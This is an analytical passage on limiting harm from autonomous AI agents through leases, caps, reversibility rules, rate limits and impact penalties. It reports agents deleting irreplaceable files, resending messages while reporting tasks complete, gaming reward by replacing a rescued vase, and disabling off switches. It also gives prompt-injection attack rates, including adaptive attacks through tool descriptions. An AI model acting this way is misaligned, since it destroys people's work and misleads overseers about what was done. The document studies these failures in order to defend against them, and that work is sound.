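Withdrawing an agent's permission partway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It has switched off the old one, copied 60% of the records and has three minutes left on its lease. If the gateway blocks everything when the lease ends, the company will have no working database when it opens in the morning, which could cost far more than the losses the allowance was meant to prevent. The agent should have left the old database running until the copy was complete,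 so that stopping at any point would leave nothing worse than an unfinished copy.

A safe stopping state is one in which the work can wait, without further action by the agent, until the overseer returns. Before the task begins, the designer has to divide the work into steps that each end in such a state. Before each step, the gateway has to check that the agent has enough time and money to finish or undo it. If the next step takes seven minutes and the lease has four minutes left, the agent should renew the lease first or not start. The lease must be at least as long as the longest step, or that step can never run. In the database example, copying might be safe to interrupt at any time, but the final switch to the new database might need two uninterrupted minutes.

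The agent may also need to act after its ordinary permission has ended. It might have to release a hotel room it has reserved, or shut down a rented server that costs €4 an hour whether or not anyone uses it. The overseer can set aside a small part of the allowance for this, say €5 of the €50, and list in advance the few actions the money can be spent on. The list has to be narrow, because if the agent could decide for itself what counts as tidying up, a hijacked agent could spend the reserved money on whatever it liked.

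Blocking new actions doesn't reverse earlier ones. A subscription or scheduled payment continues after the lease ends because another company is carrying it out. The overseer therefore needs a record of what the agent has finished and what is still running. The gateway should store this record where the overseer can read it even if the agent's computer never comes back online. Where possible, the gateway can also require anything the agent starts to end no later than the lease does, so that a rented server, for example, doesn't keep running after the agent stops.

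## Can a cap bound actions other than payments?

A card's offline limit works because every purchase has a price. An AI agent can also take actions that have no price, such as sending messages, deleting folders and publishing software. Whether a cap is useful for these actions depends on what it counts and how much damage a single action can do.

### When does a cap bound the harm?

A spending cap keeps harm within a known maximum that people can live with under five conditions:

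- The enforcement point knows the most an action could cost before it allows the action.
- Costs add up, so two actions together do no more harm than the sum of their separate costs.
- The count covers every route to harm.
- Somebody can repair the loss or absorb it.
- Somebody has agreed in advance to bear it.

Small card payments largely meet these conditions. The chip receives the price before it responds, and two €40 purchases cost €80. The chip counts its offline payments, although in 2014 many British cards didn't count those in foreign currencies. A bank can easily absorb a €150 loss, and it accepted that risk when it set the limit. A theft also causes the cardholder trouble that doesn't show up in a bank account, but this is usually modest.

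For actions without a price, a designer can fall back on counting them:

*most harm = number of actions allowed × worst harm from one action*

Five emails can do five times as much harm as the worst single email, so a cap on the number of emails doesn't bound the harm until someone estimates how much the worst one could do.

*CASEL* (2026) describes an optional running total of an agent's estimated expected harm, which stops the agent from acting directly when its next action would push the total over a budget. An action with a 2% chance of causing a €500 loss would use up €10. Total expected harm stays within the budget if every estimate is at least as high as the action's true expected harm. *CASEL* calls this "conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee", because an estimate that is right on average will be too low for some actions. Even with perfect estimates, an agent with €10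 left could cause the €500 loss, whereas a card's cap limits the actual loss.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses an approach from insurance instead. The system sorts an agent's actions into seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders, and charges the riskier ones against a shrinking reserve. The reserve needed to release half of the agent's authority to act varied 22-fold across four test settings, so a budget that suits one job may be useless for another. Small payments carry no charge, so the reserve alone wouldn't stop an agent from splitting a large refund into many small ones, though Chen says a companion paper deals with splitting.

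### Five actions compared

The table shows where each kind of action departs from the card payment, and which rule comes closest to an offline allowance.

| Action | Main difficulty | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Some purchases create later costs | A running total, backed by a count |
| Sending messages | One message can cost far more than another | A list of permitted recipients, backed by a count |
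| Deleting files | One deletion can destroy something irreplaceable | A reversible-only rule |
| Releasing software | The harm grows with the number of users, who haven't agreed to bear it | A rate limit on how many users receive it |
| Disclosing a secret | The first disclosure does most of the damage | A flat refusal without approval |

#### Buying

An ordinary purchase by an agent meets the conditions about as well as a card payment does. A subscription should count against the cap at its full cost from the start. However, the price doesn't measure losses to other people. If a hijacked agent spends €10 on a web address for a fraudulent shop, the owner loses €10, but the shop's victims may lose thousands.

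#### Sending messages

The number of emails an AI agent sends is a poor measure of risk. Ten emails about a meeting do little harm, but one email accepting a supplier's offer can commit a company to a contract. Restricting who can receive the agent's messages is more useful than capping how many it sends, because many of the worst outcomes require a message to reach an outsider.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on single actions, such as "only to this address", and limits on totals, such as "at most three emails". An AI model derives the limits from the user's request, and a conventional program enforces them. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data, 53.7% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Limits on single actions reduced that to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%.

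A cap on the number of actions also prevents accidental repeats. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found that agents that received unclear error messages were no more careful about resending emails and comments than about reversible actions. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with at least one duplicated action, the agent reported the task as completed, so the user had little reason to check. A limit of one message per recipient prevents such duplicates when each message is deducted from the limit before it is sent, as in Agenra.

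Chen is stricter and would require a person's approval for any action that binds an outsider, such as an email recipient. An agent that writes 50 emails a day could then need 50 approvals. Keeping a list of familiar recipients and requiring approval only for new ones seems a better use of people's attention.

#### Deleting files

In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server. The deletion reportedly erased months of work a few weeks before the release date and left the show unable to air (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

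A cap on the number of deletions would have offered little protection. If one command can delete the folder that holds a season, even a limit of one deletion allows the whole season to be lost. A cap on the number of files deleted is hardly better, because a finished season may be a few very large files, while a harmless clean-up may remove thousands of temporary ones.

A rate limit helps when the damage is spread over many files. In another case, a programming agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. A limit of ten files a minute would have held it to about 17 in that time, but those 17 could still include the only copy of an episode.

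A better rule allows only deletions that somebody can reverse. The agent could move files to a bin that it can't empty, or delete only files that have a copy it can't reach. With such a copy, the television company could have restored the season it lost, though this would have taken some time.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a way to score actions by how fully they can be reversed. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score, and one that can be only partly remedied gets a lower score. If reversal depends on a condition, such as a time limit, the action scores zero once the condition no longer holds. Using something up permanently also scores zero, as does an effect outside the system.

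Allowing only reversible actions can make some agents more likely to act on incomplete information. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests of 13 agents that had incomplete information. When researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one, four agents became 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act in one version of the test. Agents also often failed to tell the user what they had done. If a bin empties after 30 days, users need to learn of a deletion before then to recover their files, so the gateway should report deletions itself.

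*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected safety failures of programming agents from reports on GitHub, and 31.1% of them involved data loss. People seldom report a task that went well, so this figure doesn't show how often agents lose data.

#### Releasing software

Suppose an agent maintains an app with 100,000 users and releases a faulty update. If only 1% of users receive it in the first hour, the fault will have reached 1,000 people instead of all 100,000 when the overseer looks at the error reports. A rate limit like this comes closest to the card's allowance, as long as the release doesn't move to the next stage until somebody has checked the reports. A release that spreads automatically has the same weakness as an allowance that refills automatically.

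The limit caps the number of users affected, but not how badly the update affects each of them. An update that leaks passwords is much worse than one that crashes. The bank chose to risk €150 on its customer, whereas these users probably don't know that an agent wrote their update. The overseer can usually restore the old version of an online service, but can't recall a program that people have already downloaded, so approval before release is safer for downloadable programs.

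#### Disclosing a secret

Once an agent has posted a confidential document on a public website, posting it again adds little harm, so a limit of one posting allows almost as much harm as a limit of a thousand. Small disclosures can also do more harm together than separately. A patient's birth date, postcode and hospital may each reveal little, but someone who collects all three may be able to identify the patient.

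No limit on the number of disclosures works well for secrets, so the gateway should refuse unless a person approves the particular disclosure. Keeping the secret from the agent is even better, for example by having the gateway hold the agent's passwords. Unlike a medical history, a password is also something the overseer can change after it leaks.

### Can all side effects share one measure?

The comparison would be simpler if deletions, messages and software releases had a common unit, as purchases do. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, have tried to build something close to one. They wanted to discourage side effects that the designer had forgotten to mention, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Their method subtracts a penalty for the agent's impact on its surroundings:

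*adjusted reward = task reward − weight × impact*

#### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by the situations that an agent puts out of reach. For every possible state of a small world, their method computes how easily the agent can reach that state now, and how easily it could have done so from a baseline, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing. The impact is the average loss:

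*impact = average over all states of (reachability from the baseline − reachability now), counting increases as zero*

Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If breaking a vase makes four of them permanently unreachable, the impact is 0.4. Breaking a second vase would make more states unreachable and raise the impact. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

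The researchers tested these measures in simple grid-based games and found that the agent's behavior depended heavily on the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

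#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and estimates how well it could achieve each one after an action, compared with doing nothing:

*impact = sum over the extra goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing| ÷ scale*

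The extra goals can be random because damage such as breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including whatever the designers really wanted. The measure penalises gains in the ability to achieve goals as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal.

The full version passed all five of the team's grid-game tests, while relative reachability failed two. In one, the agent disabled its off switch, and in the other it put the rescued vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass too if it used their baseline and counted gains, so the tests don't show that measuring goals is better than measuring states.

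*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of states, using a single extra goal. Across four tasks, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty. It earned more reward in two tasks, about the same in one and less in the other. In one task, raising the penalty's weight far enough made the agent stop moving.

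#### Work since 2020

Recent work on tool-using agents often checks whether an individual action is reversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) discusses the earlier penalties alongside newer checks such as POLAR and Progent. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility preservation to keep the long-run rate of violations near a chosen target. They consider their method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

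#### Why these measures don't supply a budget

An overseer can't simply allow an agent "0.4 of impact" overnight, because the figure depends on the baseline against which impact is measured. Doing nothing is one possible baseline, but it isn't always safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a driver on a motorway, who will probably crash by doing nothing.

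A small change can also do more harm than a large one. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that is penalised according to the weight of its waste. The plant could choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. To prevent this, someone has to judge which changes matter, and a universal measure was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. One contributor to the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* suspects that no measure can be both useful and free of such judgements, but adds that one that relies on them could still be worthwhile if it were easier than teaching an agent everything people value.

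Impact scores also don't add up like euros. A €10 purchase uses up €10 whatever the balance. One version of attainable utility preservation, however, divides the change in an agent's ability to achieve a set of extra goals by its total ability to achieve them. If that total is 100, losing 10 gives an impact of 0.1. If it has already fallen to 50, losing another 10 gives 0.2.

Both methods also penalize impact instead of capping it, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any impact. Lindner and colleagues add that the range of useful penalty weights may be very small and hard to find safely. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is unmanageable beyond grid games. Still, both methods support the idea behind the reversible-only rule, which is that an agent should keep options open when nobody can say exactly what it ought to protect.

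### What can get past a cap?

#### Small steps with a harmful result

An agent can do serious harm through a series of permitted actions. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a detail into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. A limit on the rate of harm per step can miss such a leak, because one leak in 20 steps is a rate of only 5% but still exposes the secret. When the researchers replayed recorded runs, a check based on this rate allowed as much harm as no check at all in three of the four settings they highlight.

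Counting actions over the whole task helps when the harm comes from repetition. Du and colleagues describe planted text that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is within the rules, but together they keep the service offline. A limit of two restarts would prevent that. The certificate leak involves no repetition, so the gateway needs a record of where the data came from and a rule against sending it out.

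Yu and colleagues built a check that follows such links and stops the agent when a risk score passes a threshold. They set the threshold from past runs so that the average share of harmful runs stays within a budget. This works only if future runs resemble past ones, and a particular batch can still exceed the budget. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a rule that looks stricter. It rejects any step whose estimated risk exceeds what is left of the budget and has the agent try something else, but it also depends on the accuracy of its estimates.

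#### Routes that nobody counted

A capable agent might find a way to cause harm that the designer didn't count. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post proposing a way to keep AI systems' impact low, quotes the requirement that no clever strategy should let an advanced agent evade the measure. Even a card's payment rules failed to meet this very high standard, as the foreign-currency gap shows.

Du and colleagues found a similar gap in their own system. In one set of tests, 6.4% of ordinary attacks succeeded, compared with 15.7% when attackers could adapt to the system. Most of the successful adaptive attacks went through the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the system had treated as trustworthy. After the researchers added a check on the descriptions, the figure fell to 1.2%.

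Agents can also accidentally do harm that a cap doesn't count. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied what agents do when their code fails after making some of its intended changes. They estimate that about a quarter of these failures led to lasting harm as the agent tried to recover. A rule that detects repeated requests found 75% of the duplicated actions but only 41% of all the harm, because agents also deleted data or ordered the wrong product.

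A list of permitted actions, like Progent's, sets a limit of zero on any action its designer didn't think of, provided that the agent can act only through the enforcement point. The list doesn't help when a permitted action has an unforeseen effect, such as when an email persuades its reader to do something the agent can't do itself. I don't see how a counter could prevent that either.

#### Many agents at once

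Separate allowances add up, and with actions other than payments, the combined harm can be greater than the sum of the individual harms. One agent that requests a web page 100 times does no damage, but 10,000 such agents make a million requests and may take the site down.

Dividing a shared total among the agents works for requests as well as money. The receiving service can also keep its own count, which covers agents with different owners. Neither method helps much with secrets, because three agents could each reveal a different harmless-looking detail to the same person, and no single service would have a record of all three.

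### What do tight limits cost?

An agent that can do almost nothing is safe but useless. Du and colleagues compared their system with 13 others, and the results on AgentDyn show how much less useful an agent can become when it is made safer.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Tool Filter, which restricts the available tools | 0.0% | 0.0% |
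| Progent | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| RATION | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Progent performed very differently in its developers' own tests, where the agent completed about as many tasks with it as without it. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to change its plans as it learns more, which makes it hard to write suitable rules beforehand. RATION's result also needs some caution because most of its developers work at Perplexity, an AI company, and they set its limits using other tasks from the same collection.

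RATION stays useful partly because some of its limits can be raised. It sets hard limits on anything the user specified, but it bases its limits on the agent's general activity on past runs. When an agent reaches one of these activity limits, the system prompts it to reconsider and then raises the limit by half, so a limit of 20 actions becomes 30, then 45. This may be a sensible way to interrupt a confused agent, but it isn't a cap, because the agent can raise the limit by continuing to ask.

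### Which actions should wait for a person?

The strongest argument for a cap is that it still works when other safeguards have failed. A cap on the number of emails can stop an agent from sending 500 to a permitted colleague, which a list of permitted recipients can't do, though the list is still needed to block a single email to a stranger. In Du and colleagues' AgentDyn tests, adding a list of permitted tools to the user's own limits reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 9.1% to 5.9%, and adding the activity limits reduced it to 1.4%. The activity limits also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, so an extra safeguard is worth adding only if the protection outweighs the loss in completed tasks.

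No combination of limits on the number of actions is enough when a single permitted action could do more damage than anyone has agreed to bear. Examples include deleting the last copy of a file, publishing a program that people will download, revealing a secret and signing a contract. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit every later attempt to put things right. Although a chatbot can express doubt about its advice, an agent can't undo an action by expressing doubt.

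Even a simple hold can prevent a lot of damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely accused agents of mistakes, and some agents responded by undoing correct work. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed a second time reduced this overcorrection by about 72%, though the agents still often confessed to mistakes they hadn't made.

An agent can sometimes continue other work while it waits for a person. Under Chen's rules, the system records a proposed deletion without carrying it out, shows what an edit would change, and saves a large payment as a draft. The agent must stop and wait for a person only before making a commitment to an outsider.

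The list of actions that need a person's approval should be short enough that people don't start approving requests by reflex. A television company could let an agent sort, rename and copy footage all night, and have it ask only before it deletes a finished episode, which should happen rarely enough for someone to read each request properly.
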